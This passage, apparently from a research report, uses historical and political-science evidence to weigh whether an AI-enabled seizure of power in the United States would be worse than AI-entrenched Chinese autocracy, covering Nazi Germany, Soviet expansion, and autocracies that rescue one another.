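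The estimate for authoritarian hegemony is also the least reliable of the four. Boix has only 74 observations, from 42 countries, for the years up to 1849. Hardly any country was democratic then, so growth might have had no effect simply because mass democracy had barely begun. The Holy Alliance had an agreed policy of stopping revolutions, whereas an American dictator might treat Beijing and Moscow as rivals.

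Boix also does not estimate how far democracy falls when the international order changes. His model has a separate term for every year, which absorbs anything that affects all countries at once, including most of the direct influence of the great powers. This leaves only the difference between richer and poorer countries.

His raw counts allow a crude estimate of the delay that a hostile international order might cause. About three quarters of countries with incomes above 3,000 dollars were democracies between the wars, but less than half were during the Cold War and about 60% were soon after it. If the international order explains the whole difference, such countries spent an average of five to ten extra years under undemocratic rule during the Cold War's 42 years. In the earlier calculation, the break-even delay was more than nine years for each person now living without free elections.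 So a change as large as the Cold War could bring the counterweight premise close to supporting the judgement by itself, but only on generous assumptions. The estimate attributes the entire gap to the great powers, and the rich countries of the 1930s were probably more favourable to democracy to begin with.

### Telling influence from a common cause

Great powers and small countries can change regime at the same time without one change causing the other. The Great Depression damaged the reputation of the Western democracies, helped bring Hitler to power and unsettled governments across Europe. Someone counting the dictatorships that appeared after 1933 could easily mistake the Depression's effects for Germany's influence. Gunitsky's models control for each country's economic growth, but not for the loss of faith in democracy that spread even to countries whose economies were recovering.

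In a 2019 roundtable on Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*), David Edelstein asks whether domestic reform may cause a shock as well as result from one. His main example is the Soviet collapse, which combined foreign pressure with political and economic disintegration at home. This possibility is less of a problem for the question of a captured democracy than for Gunitsky, because it makes the Soviet Union a case of a leading power whose regime changed from within, though in the opposite direction. Boix finds that the proportion of democracies stayed between 30% and 40% from 1960 to 1990, then rose to almost two thirds by the end of the century. But the Soviet Union lost its power at the same time as it changed its regime, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

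Countries also influence their neighbours. Boix added the proportion of democracies on each country's continent to his model and found that a higher proportion made transitions to democracy more likely but did not make breakdowns less likely. Adding this variable reduced the estimated effect of the authoritarian and neutral orders on transitions by about a third. Gunitsky accepts that great powers do not start every democratic wave. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, his comparison of thirteen waves over more than two centuries, separates those that began with a change among the great powers from those that spread through links between countries.

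Regressions are of limited use with so few shocks. Historians can instead examine whether plotters named a foreign model, whether foreign money or weapons arrived, and whether any democracy tried to help. The case they have studied this way is also the closest one to a takeover inside a leading industrial and scientific democracy.

### Germany after 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Germany had been a democracy for only fourteen years, and since 1930 its chancellors had governed largely by presidential decree. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police jailed thousands of communists. On 23 March, with armed stormtroopers in and around the hall, parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. By mid-July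 the Nazis were the only legal party. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the presidency, and every soldier swore an oath of obedience to him personally.

These events took eighteen months and resemble Davidson's story about the president and the drones. The soldiers' oath was a human version of singular loyalty, but Hitler still had to worry that some officers would break it.

In *International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe*, Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup (2016) examined how far the change in Germany affected other countries. They sorted 26 European states into three groups by their prospects for democracy, using economic development, ethnic divisions, the power of landlords and experience of democracy before the First World War. They followed Poland, Austria and Denmark from 1919 to 1938 and looked more briefly at the rest. They distinguished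 *demonstration effects*, in which events abroad inspire or alarm people at home, from direct pressure by a great power.

Nazi Germany's example did much more than foreign pressure to spread dictatorship in the 1930s. Estonia and Latvia had coups in 1934, the king of Bulgaria set up a dictatorship that same year, and Greece and Romania followed in 1936 and 1938, mostly without foreign interference. The new ruler was often a conservative who seized power to stop local fascists, as Konstantin Päts did in Estonia. Nazi success made dictatorship look like the future, which influenced even people who had no wish to be Nazis.

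Austria was the main exception. Mussolini had been sending arms and money to a right-wing militia there since 1928. In March 1933, weeks after Hitler took office, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss closed the Austrian parliament. Germany then encouraged Austrian Nazis to carry out a terror campaign and backed their failed putsch of July 1934, in which they killed Dollfuss. Mussolini moved troops to the border and Germany backed down. Germany annexed Austria in 1938, after Hitler and Mussolini had become allies. For a while, autocratic Italy had restrained Germany in Austria when no liberal power was doing so.

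The German example had very little effect in Denmark. On the day Hitler became chancellor, Denmark's main parties agreed on a broad package of economic and social reforms. Parliament later banned political uniforms and tightened the law on weapons, and the extremist parties stayed small. The Dutch parties became more committed to democracy after seeing what had happened in Germany. All ten countries in the strongest group, most of them in north-western Europe, withstood the German example.

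Germany occupied Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France in 1940. Established democracy had kept these countries from emulating the German regime, but it did not protect them from German coercion. By late 1942 the regime controlled most of the continent, from the Atlantic coast of France to the Caucasus. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and their allies did not destroy it until May 1945.

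The cases that Møller and colleagues list are a reason for some caution about how much of this came from Germany. They name six coups outside Italy from 1922 to 1932, in Spain, Bulgaria, Albania, Greece, Poland and Yugoslavia. For 1933 to 1938 they name six takeovers outside Germany, or seven with General Franco's revolt in Spain. The pace roughly doubled, but the Depression had started by then and democracy was already failing across the region. The clearer change was in severity. The dictatorships of the 1920s generally kept multiparty elections and moderate repression, while those of the 1930s became much harsher.

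Historians also dispute whether Germany's rise was a hegemonic shock. In the discussion by Hyde and colleagues, Kyle Lascurettes points out that Germany never overtook the United States in relative power in the 1930s. The evidence still persuaded him that Germany's economic recovery gave Nazism great prestige while people blamed the Depression on the American system. But he wonders whether outsiders sometimes misjudge how well a regime is doing.

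### How far the German case carries over

The resemblance is strongest in the method. A legally appointed leader used emergency powers, intimidation and an obedient parliament to take control of a country that had some of the world's best science and industry. The regime then extended its power well beyond its borders, and, as Caplan stressed, only military defeat ended it.

The case also supports the claim that a usurper can waste what he inherits. The Nazi regime drove out Albert Einstein and many other Jewish and dissident scientists. Hans Bethe lost his university post in 1933 and by 1943 was leading the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, where the United States built the atomic bomb. An American usurper might lose engineers in the same way, at least until AI could do their work.

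The analogy fails in other respects. Germany in 1933 was a recovering middle-sized power, not the leading one. It had lost a world war, its army was small, and its democracy was young and already failing. The United States has a much longer democratic tradition, so a seizure of power there is probably less likely, but a usurper who succeeded would start from a far stronger position.

More importantly, Germany was never the main counterweight to autocracy. When it became a dictatorship, the United States, the strongest democracy, was still free and eventually fought it. The German case therefore shows how far a captured power can reach, but little about what happens when the captured country is the one others rely on for rescue. If somebody captured the United States, no stronger democracy would remain to intervene as the United States did in the 1940s, and though China might resist him, it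 would not do so to defend democracy.

Nuclear weapons make the difference larger, because nobody could invade the United States as the Allies invaded Germany. The fact that Nazi rule lasted only twelve years is therefore less reassuring.

Møller and colleagues found no sign that Britain, France or the United States actively supported smaller democracies under threat. Britain quickly accepted Józef Piłsudski after his 1926 coup in Poland, hoping he would bring stability and strengthen the country against the Soviet Union. When France criticised Dollfuss, Britain tried to get it to tone down the criticism. Møller and colleagues argue that Boix overstates what democratic powers do for other countries, and that the balance of power matters mainly because it determines which regimes look like successful examples.

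That changes the counterweight premise from a claim about force to one about example, but does not refute it. Møller and colleagues still think that today's pro-democratic examples depend on most of the great powers being democracies. In 2016 they wrote that this could end if an established great power's democracy broke down or if autocratic powers rose. They thought the second more realistic, which is a judgement about how likely each is, not how severe.

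### An American retreat is weaker than a capture

The United States has been withdrawing support from democracy abroad without becoming a dictatorship, which gives a partial test of the premise. In 2019 Susan Hyde already thought that American claims to support democracy abroad had little credibility left, and Edelstein asked whether the country was inflicting a hegemonic shock on itself. The withdrawal went much further in 2025. The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, including some that had paid for election monitoring, independent journalism and civic groups. The agency closed in July.

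It is too early to see the effect on other countries' governments. Gunitsky's largest estimates rest on five-year changes in power and Boix works mostly in ten-year steps, so a real effect might not show until the 2030s. One reason to expect an effect is that during Latin America's turn to democracy in the late twentieth century, transitions were more common when American aid for democracy was larger. But Washington may have sent more money where change was already under way, which would make the aid look more effective than it was.

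The 1920s are an older example of retreat. After the First World War the United States returned to isolationism and Britain turned to its empire, and over the following decade several fragile democracies fell. But Møller and colleagues find that democracy kept some of its prestige until 1933. Its standing collapsed when a major power had become a dictatorship and was visibly prospering. The comparison is imperfect, since Mussolini had already taken power in Italy and the Depression came in between, but it fits the idea that withdrawing support for democracy does less damage than changing sides.

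Gunitsky's three mechanisms show why capture is so much worse.

| Mechanism | American retreat | American capture |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | American power protects fewer democracies | American power can threaten democracies |
| Inducement | Aid and favours stop | Aid, trade and access to AI can reward dictators |
| Emulation | The American example loses some of its appeal | The best-known democracy has failed, and plotters elsewhere can copy the method |

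A retreat is also reversible. The next president can restore the aid budget, and governments abroad know it, so a dictator who depends on American indifference has to plan for its end. A usurper who has secured his hold on power removes that prospect. The effects of the aid cuts therefore can't measure what a seizure of power would do. The harm from a capture could be large even if those effects turn out to be small, but serious effects would support the premise, since a capture would presumably include the same withdrawal and add more.

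### Whether other democracies could fill the gap

One objection to the counterweight premise is that the United States does not support democracy alone. By Davidson's figures, its rich democratic allies together produce about as much as it does. They could replace most American aid for democracy, because it is small compared with their military budgets. The European Union can also offer access to its market in exchange for political reform, an inducement of the kind Gunitsky describes.

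Boix's finding about neighbours supports this reply. If a high proportion of democracies on a continent makes further transitions more likely, Europe can keep exerting that influence without the United States. Countries can emulate a rich neighbour that lacks a large army, and Denmark and the Netherlands show that well-established democracies can maintain their own institutions.

Boix's findings about alliances point the other way. Alliance with the United States measurably affected whether smaller countries became or stayed democratic, but alliance with Britain, France, Germany or Japan did not. These lesser powers may have had too little to offer, or cared too little about their allies' governments. His data also cover both world wars and the age of empire, when some of those countries were dictatorships and others ruled colonies, so the findings are weak evidence about what the European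 Union might do now.

Security is harder to replace than money. Britain and France had the resources to support Austrian democracy in 1933 but chose not to because they put the balance of power first. Without American protection, today's democracies would have similar reasons to keep on good terms with useful dictators while they rebuilt their own armies. If the United States only withdrew, other democracies would be free to try to take its place, but if someone had seized power there, its government could withhold chips, trade or military protection from any country that tried.

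## The record of autocracies that expanded abroad

The break-even calculation assumed that an entrenched Chinese party would rule 1.4 billion people, which is right only if the party never rules anyone outside China. Autocracies have often ruled foreigners. Stalin had eliminated every serious rival by 1939, and within ten years he controlled half of Europe. If secure dictators usually behave like this, counting only the regime's own citizens greatly understates the harm of entrenchment, which weakens the case for judging an American seizure worse.

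### Two regimes that expanded and two that did not

| Regime | Was it secure at home first? | What it took or imposed | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union from 1944 | Yes | Land from several neighbours, and communist governments in six countries | American forces in western Europe, and the risk of nuclear war |
| Russia from 2014 | Mostly | Crimea, then much of eastern and southern Ukraine | Ukraine's army, with Western weapons and money |
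| Spain from 1939 | Yes | Tangier, for five years | Poverty, and dependence on imported food and oil |
| North Korea from 1953 | Only by the late 1950s | No territory | The alliance between the United States and South Korea |

The Soviet gains resulted from a war that Germany started. As the Red Army drove the Germans back in 1944 and 1945, it occupied Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, eastern Germany and, for a few months, most of Czechoslovakia. Over the next three years local communists, backed by Soviet power, arrested opponents, rigged elections and absorbed or banned rival parties. About 90 million people lived in those six countries, half as many as in the Soviet Union.

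The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe by force. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and in 1968 they led the invasion that ended Czechoslovakia's reforms. But Soviet troops went no further west. Stalin withdrew from northern Iran in 1946 under American and British pressure, and in 1949 he lifted his blockade of West Berlin after Western aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year.

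Control through local communists could also weaken over time. By the 1960s Romania was following its own foreign policy, and it refused to join the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. According to a contribution to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, this is a general problem when a victor merely installs a puppet regime, because leaders change in both countries, their interests diverge, and the old disputes return.

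In 2014 Vladimir Putin ruled Russia firmly, but less completely than Stalin had. He controlled national television and parliament, but tens of thousands of people had marched against him in Moscow two years earlier. In February 2014 protests in Kyiv drove out a president friendly to Russia, and within days Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea. Russia then armed separatists in eastern Ukraine and, in February 2022, invaded the whole country. By the end of 2024 it held nearly a fifth of Ukraine.

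Russia's seizure of Crimea fits a pattern that Altman (2020) describes in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*. Attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them continued. Earlier scholars, who had less complete data, thought a norm against taking territory had almost ended conquest by 1975. Attackers now tend to grab a small area quickly and hope to avoid a war. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine returned to the older and bloodier method of trying to take a whole country.

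No foreign government sent its army to fight for Ukraine in 2022, but Western weapons, money and intelligence made a great difference. In 2025 the United States gave almost no new aid, European governments increased theirs, and Russia's advance stayed slow. This is good evidence that other democracies can replace part of American support, though they did so partly by buying American weapons, which a hostile US government could refuse to sell.

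Francisco Franco won Spain's civil war in 1939 and ruled until he died in 1975. He wanted more territory, and in June 1940 he occupied the international city of Tangier. That October he asked Hitler for French Morocco and other French colonies in return for joining the war, but Hitler thought he was asking too much. Spain was short of food and depended on imported food and oil that the British navy could block, so Franco stayed out of the war, apart from sending volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. He left Tangier in 1945 and later gave up most of Spain's African colonies.

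Kim Il Sung invaded South Korea in June 1950, before he had secured his position at home. He had Stalin's approval, but an American-led United Nations force drove him back. He purged the rival factions in his party only after the armistice of 1953. His dynasty has gained no territory since, but it has continued to attack South Korea. North Korean commandos tried to kill the South's president in 1968, and North Korean agents bombed a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115 people. American troops have stayed in the South throughout.

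The two regimes that stayed within their borders did so largely because stronger powers blocked them, so neither is good evidence that entrenchment makes a ruler content with what he has.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The 50% rate of expansion in this comparison comes from choosing two regimes that expanded and two that did not. If ten of 100 entrenched autocracies since 1945 had expanded, choosing two from each group would still give a rate of 50%, five times the true one. Examples recalled from memory are skewed in a similar way, because people write far more about Stalin's conquests than about dictators who never crossed a border.

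Other biases make dictatorships look more peaceful than they are. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, lost them to Britain ten weeks later, and were out of power by the end of the next year. A list of long-lasting dictatorships omits regimes like theirs, so it contains too many cautious ones. It also includes regimes that stayed peaceful only because they were deterred.

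A proper estimate of how often autocracies start conflicts has to include all autocracies and compare the number of years in which each could have started a conflict with the number in which it did. Even that gives only the historical rate, from a world that included a powerful democratic United States.

### Which dictators start conflicts

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictatorships in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), using data on militarised disputes from 1946 to 1999, which cover threats and shows of force as well as wars. She sorted the regimes by whether insiders could punish the leader for a foolish war, and by whether the leader and those insiders were civilians or military officers.

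| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders can punish the leader** | "Machine", such as China after Mao | "Junta", such as Argentina in 1982 |
| **Nobody can punish the leader** | "Boss", such as Stalin | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Machines were no more belligerent than democracies. Juntas started more disputes, which Weeks attributes to officers being more inclined than civilians to see force as a solution. Bosses and strongmen also started more. Nobody could restrain them, and she argues that men who fight their way to personal rule tend to like using force.

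Geography may partly explain the finding about juntas. Armies are more likely to take power in countries that face territorial threats, and those countries get into more disputes whoever governs them. When statistical models control for those threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear. This objection applies much less to civilian bosses, who are more relevant to this report.

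Weeks's categories support the judgement that a seizure of power in the United States would be worse. Someone who seized power there would be a boss, or a strongman if he came from the armed forces, and both types start more conflicts than average. The Chinese Communist Party after Mao was a machine, and it has fought nothing larger than border clashes since a short war with Vietnam in 1979.

But the party has been moving toward one-man rule. Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has purged many senior generals. AI could complete the change by replacing the insiders who could still punish him. Entrenching the party is therefore quite a different danger from entrenching one man within it, and Weeks's results make the second look much more like an American seizure of power.

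Regime type alone does not explain aggression abroad. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are deeply autocratic, yet Hagerdal (2021) notes that they have kept modest armed forces, started few disputes and remained close American allies, while some other oil states built large armies and attacked their neighbours. The Saudi-led intervention in Yemen from 2015 shows that this restraint can lapse. The Gulf monarchies also rely on American protection, so their record is weak evidence of how they would behave without it.

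### Why rulers impose their systems on others

The Soviet Union took land in eastern Europe and also decided how its neighbours there would be governed. Owen counted 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to create or preserve domestic institutions in another (*The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions*, 2002). In his later book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, he puts the number above 200 since 1510. The targets tended to be strategically important and already unstable, as eastern Europe was in 1945 and Ukraine was in 2014.

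In *The Ideas-Power Nexus*, Owen mentions many kinds of regime that intervened abroad to shape other countries' governments, including monarchies, communist and fascist states, Catholic and Protestant states, and liberal democracies. An extended version of his list, which adds covert operations such as the American and British coup in Iran in 1953, has 81 entries for 1944 to 1999, with a separate entry for each intervening country and each target. Thirteen of the Soviet Union's 14 interventions promoted its own kind of government. Only 12 of the United States' 23 promoted democracy, and most of those were in countries freed or occupied at the end of the Second World War.

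These counts have the same weakness as the four cases, since they include only states that intervened. They still suggest that power matters at least as much as regime type. A usurper in Washington would take over a state with long practice in changing other countries' governments, and would have less reason than his predecessors to set up free ones.

The cases cluster in three periods, which Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on The Clash of Ideas in World Politics*, gives as 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 onwards. Owen attributes this timing to elites who disagreed deeply about the best form of government and felt unsafe. A ruler who fears that a rival system abroad will inspire his opponents at home has a reason to suppress that system. If he feels safer, for instance because better repression has entrenched him, he can worry less about how other countries govern themselves.

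If AI made the Chinese Communist Party completely secure, the party might therefore care less about what kind of government its neighbours have. Haas doubts that ideological conflict fades so easily. He points out that when one system is clearly more successful, its supporters relax but supporters of the other stay afraid. Russia's tsars hesitated for years to ally with republican France, despite strong military reasons, because they feared its influence on Russian society. On his view, an entrenched party would relax only if its control were so complete that the success of free countries no longer worried it.

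Security at home can also encourage expansion, because a ruler whom nobody can remove risks less by starting a war. Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980 and gained almost nothing, then seized Kuwait in 1990 and lost it within seven months, and he was still in power twelve years later. Entrenchment may therefore weaken one motive for expansion but also remove a main reason for caution. Neither Owen's data nor Weeks's can show which effect is larger, because no regime has yet been as secure as AI might make one.

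On Owen's account, a new American dictator would at first be in the most dangerous position. He would be unsure of his hold on power, and neighboring free countries would shelter his opponents and remind Americans of what they had lost. He would have both a strong motive to bring down democracies abroad and the armed forces to do it.

### What regional expansion does to the comparison

If an entrenched China gained control of foreign populations half the size of its own, as the Soviet Union did, it would rule 2.1 billion people. An American seizure would then need a chance of becoming global above (2.1 − 0.34) ÷ 7.86, or 22%, to be expected to affect more people than China's entrenchment. Without that expansion, the threshold is 13%.

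The American usurper might also expand regionally, but controlling Canada and Mexico would lower the threshold only to 21%, because their populations are small. Regional conquest therefore weakens the judgement only slightly, and it is a large assumption. Since 1949 China has annexed Tibet, in 1950–51, and built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, but the Chinese Communist Party has never set up a bloc of satellite states like Stalin's.

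### Taiwan

Taiwan, the territory that China is most likely to fight for, has about 23 million people. Adding them to China's population raises the threshold only from 13.5% to 13.8%. Taiwan matters to the comparison because its factories make almost all of the leading AI chips, so a regional war could change who leads in AI.

US officials are more confident about China's preparations than about its intentions. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had told the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to do so. The Pentagon judged in its 2025 report on Chinese military power that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but neither the Pentagon nor Burns estimated the probability of an attack in these assessments.

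In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the results of a war game it had played 24 times. In most rounds the United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated a Chinese landing, but the Americans typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, it lost. A war game depends on its designers' assumptions, but the difference between those results is large and easy to explain, because no country other than the United States could sink an invasion fleet on the same scale.

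Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of its output, and that a blockade without an invasion would cost about half as much.

It is much less certain that China would gain the lead in AI. It would have to capture the chip factories intact, keep their engineers working, and run the factories without spare parts, chemicals and software from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If the factories stopped, the United States would keep its lead at first. China would gain later, as old chips wore out and its own factories made a larger share of a much smaller supply.

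In the formula behind the break-even table, each percentage point added to the chance that China's rulers gain global reach raises the threshold for the American seizure by about 0.87 points. If there is a 20% chance that China takes Taiwan, and a 10% chance that this then gives it a global reach it would otherwise have lacked, the threshold rises by 1.7 points, to about 15%. Someone who thinks a conquest of Taiwan would probably decide the AI race could raise the 10% to 50%, which would put the threshold at 22%.

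Those figures treat the two dangers as separate, but the war game suggests they are linked. If Taiwan's fate depends on American intervention, whoever rules the United States can decide it. A usurper might let China take the island in return for China not opposing him elsewhere, and part of the harm from Chinese expansion would then result from the American seizure of power. Or he might defend Taiwan more fiercely than an elected president would, because his power would depend on its chips.

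### The outside check

People who think a seizure of power in the United States would be worse have a strong reply to the historical record. Autocracies that expanded took neighbouring countries until a stronger power stopped them. The United States was central to nearly every case. It led the force that saved South Korea, kept troops in western Europe, and supplied much of what Ukraine fought with. If somebody seized power in the United States, foreign autocrats trying to expand would face weaker opposition, and the American dictator would have no opponent of comparable strength.

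This supports the counterweight premise better than the evidence about overthrowing dictators does. American power kept more countries from falling to autocracies. The Kim dynasty rules about 26 million people, and would rule nearly 80 million if its 1950 invasion of South Korea had succeeded. But the United States did not try to free Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Autocracies have also stopped aggressive dictatorships, so the reply overstates how much the check depends on a democracy. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting that destroyed Hitler's army. Communist Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, while the United States backed the ousted government's claim to Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. If a usurper in Washington set out to dominate the world, Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons would still restrain him. But dictators who check one another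 tend to replace a conquered regime with one of their own, as Stalin did in Poland and Vietnam did in Cambodia, so the people there may gain little freedom.

### If AI makes conquest cheaper

Conquest has historically been limited partly by the need for large numbers of willing people, which AI could reduce. Military planners commonly estimate that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that estimate, Ukraine, with about 41 million people, would have required 820,000 soldiers, and Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000. Taiwan would require 460,000. Robots could supply those numbers without the soldiers' deaths that turn a public against a war. When Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and a ruler with an automated army would not need to call up anyone.

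AI could also make conquests last. The Soviet empire in Europe ended in 1989 largely because Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save its governments, and local police and soldiers were not always willing to shoot without his support. A conqueror who ran an occupied country through AI systems loyal to him would have no local leaders who might distance themselves from him, as Romania's did from Moscow, and no officers who might refuse an order.

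Defenders would have the same technology. In Ukraine, cheap drones made it very dangerous for either side to cross open ground, and they would also threaten an invasion fleet crossing to Taiwan. If conquest becomes easier, an autocracy would probably gain the most against countries that have neither good AI nor an ally that will lend it to them. The United States could lend its AI to many countries while it stays democratic and ahead in AI.

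China may be an exception, because replacing soldiers with machines takes factories as much as advanced AI. It leads in industrial robots and makes most of the world's small drones, so it might build an automated army faster than the United States could, even with AI half a year behind. If that is right, an entrenched Chinese Communist Party could expand further than the Soviet Union did before anyone stopped it. Someone who seized power in the United States would have better AI and far more compute but fewer factories, and their early conquests would probably depend on existing US forces.

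## Studies of autocracies that help one another

Unfree government could cover most of the world without any country conquering another. If AI helped every current dictator stay in power, and dictators rescued one another from trouble, billions of people could live under rulers they had no way to remove. It would then be wrong to compare an American seizure of power with the entrenchment of a single autocracy, because each entrenched regime would help keep the others in power. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much autocrats help one another and whether their quarrels undo that help.

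### Foreign rescues

In February 2011 protesters in Bahrain, a small island kingdom off the Saudi coast, began demanding political reform. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived as a force of the Gulf Cooperation Council, an organisation of six Arab monarchies. *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz 2017) points out that the Saudi troops took no direct part in the repression but freed Bahraini forces to carry it out. The council also set up a fund of 20 billion dollars for Bahrain and Oman. Bahrain, which had about 600,000 citizens, used part of its share to create 20,000 jobs in the interior ministry. The Saudi rulers were also protecting themselves, since they feared the unrest would spread to the Shia minority in their own Eastern Province.

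Russia kept Alexander Lukashenko in power in Belarus without sending troops. In August 2020, after 26 years in office, he claimed 80% of the vote in a rigged election, and hundreds of thousands of people marched against him. Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a police reserve to send if events got out of control, though it never had to cross the border. In September he also promised a loan of 1.5 billion dollars. Naunihal Singh argues in his study of coups that armed forces follow whoever they expect to win, and Putin's promise of help gave Belarusian officers good reason to expect Lukashenko to win.

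In January 2022 protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into riots, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for help from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. About 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, began arriving the next day. They guarded airports and government buildings while Kazakh forces did the shooting. More than 200 people died in the unrest, and the alliance's troops left within two weeks.

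Foreign forces did very little fighting in any of these countries, which suggests that modest help can save a ruler whose own forces are still mostly obedient. AI could make such help even easier to give, because a patron could lend drones or surveillance systems without risking soldiers. But a ruler whose own machines never disobeyed would need a patron less.

Help from other autocracies sometimes fails, and autocracies do not always help one another. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia also backed the rulers of Egypt and Yemen, but both fell. The Gulf monarchies called for a no-fly zone against Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, and Saudi Arabia supported the rebels fighting Bashar al-Assad in Syria. Assad stayed in power with Russian and Iranian help until December 2024, when Russia was busy with its war in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. In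 2010, the Russian-led alliance that later rescued Tokayev turned down a request from Kyrgyzstan's interim government for troops to stop ethnic violence.

A patron can lose the ruler it backs and still get the kind of regime it wants, as happened in Egypt. Saudi Arabia cut its aid after Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood in 2012. About a week after the army overthrew him in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kuwait announced aid worth 12 billion dollars. The survival of that kind of regime matters more to the objection than the survival of any one dictator, because a worldwide autocratic order could last even if its individual rulers were replaced.

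### Whether ties lengthen a regime's life

Tansey and colleagues studied 250 autocratic regimes between 1949 and 2008. They measured each regime's trade, migration and diplomatic ties with all other autocracies, and its distance from them. They estimated how these ties changed the regime's risk of breaking down in a given year. The table gives their estimates for a tie that is stronger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much regimes differ.

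| Tie to other autocracies | One standard deviation | Fall in the yearly risk of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 18.3% of national income | 86% |
| Diplomatic missions | 4.6 per million inhabitants | 39% |
| Migration | 8.9% of the population | 24% |
| Nearness | 186,652 km less distance, added up over all autocracies | 17% |

The trade figure looks very large partly because it describes a change in trade that few countries could make. Bahrain's trade with Saudi Arabia was 42% of its income in the 2000s, but Egypt's was less than 1%. If a regime raised its trade with autocracies by 2% of national income, the same estimate would imply that its risk of breakdown fell by about 20%. In the trade data, regimes broke down in 206 out of 3,912 country-years, or 5.3% a year, which implies an average life of about 19 years. Cutting that risk by a fifth would lengthen the average life to about 24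 years, so a worldwide order of such regimes would be more stable than today's but far from permanent.

In these data, a breakdown includes the replacement of one dictatorship by another. A longer-lived regime therefore does not always mean less democracy, since its people might otherwise have lived under a different dictator.

Long-lived regimes also have more time to build up trade and open embassies, so survival may cause the ties. To reduce this problem, Tansey and colleagues tested whether ties from several years earlier predicted survival. The effect of trade remained statistically significant at lags of up to four years but not at five, and the effect of diplomatic ties was no longer significant at two. They also argue that an autocracy's long survival does not itself attract migrants. This is less convincing for the Gulf monarchies, whose wealth and stability attract millions of workers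 from other autocracies. Distance is the best evidence against reverse causation, since a regime's survival does not change how far it is from other autocracies, but neighbours resemble one another in many ways that could affect how long they last.

Two other results count against the idea that Beijing sustains a worldwide autocratic order. Ties to China and Russia protected regimes no more than ties to autocracies in general did, and regimes that traded more with those two countries were more likely to break down. But weak regimes may have sought out powerful patrons, which would make the patrons' support look ineffective even if it helped. The data also end in 2008, before China became as rich and active abroad as it is now.

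The other result is that young regimes were better protected when a larger share of the world's countries were autocracies, but by the published estimates this benefit was gone by the time a regime was six or seven years old. This counts against the objection, since the regimes most likely to use AI for entrenchment are generally much older.

Ties between autocracies were nevertheless growing. By the end of the period, trade and migration between them were at their highest levels since 1948, relative to their economies and populations. Trade rose even with China excluded, and it rose while the number of autocracies was falling.

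### Organisations of autocrats

Regional organisations can turn these ties into regular cooperation. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, Cottiero and Haggard (2022) studied 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010. They used democracy scores from the V-Dem research project, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each government and year, they averaged the scores of its fellow members across all the regional organisations it belonged to, and checked whether governments with more autocratic partners became less democratic.

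Governments with more autocratic partners were later slightly more autocratic themselves. When a government's partners were more autocratic by one standard deviation (1.87 points), its own score was lower by 0.07 points after one year, 0.18 after three and 0.31 after five. The five-year estimate has a standard error of 0.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only 3% of the scale.

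Rulers who never intended to liberalise may be the ones who join such organisations. Cottiero and Haggard tried to correct for this by first estimating which governments were likely to join, but the correction is only as good as the estimate. They found no similar effect on democracies, which makes it less likely that the result reflects a general trend. However, the relationship did not hold when they gave richer partners more weight, which they attribute to the concentration of wealth in democracies.

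As in the study of ties, China does not stand out as the cause. Autocracies that belonged to more of the same organisations as Russia became less democratic over five years, while those that belonged to more of the same organisations as China became slightly more democratic. These estimates stop in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party.

Of the 29 most autocratic organisations in Cottiero and Haggard's study, 24 have agreements on police cooperation, 20 have sent observers to members' elections, and 19 give members loans or grants. Twelve have intervened militarily in a member state, though the study's definition of intervention includes peacekeeping. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its satellites, shows why members might want such intervention. In 1968, before the Pact invaded Czechoslovakia, the leaders of Poland and East Germany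 feared that Czechoslovak reforms would spread to their own countries and pressed for a tougher response.

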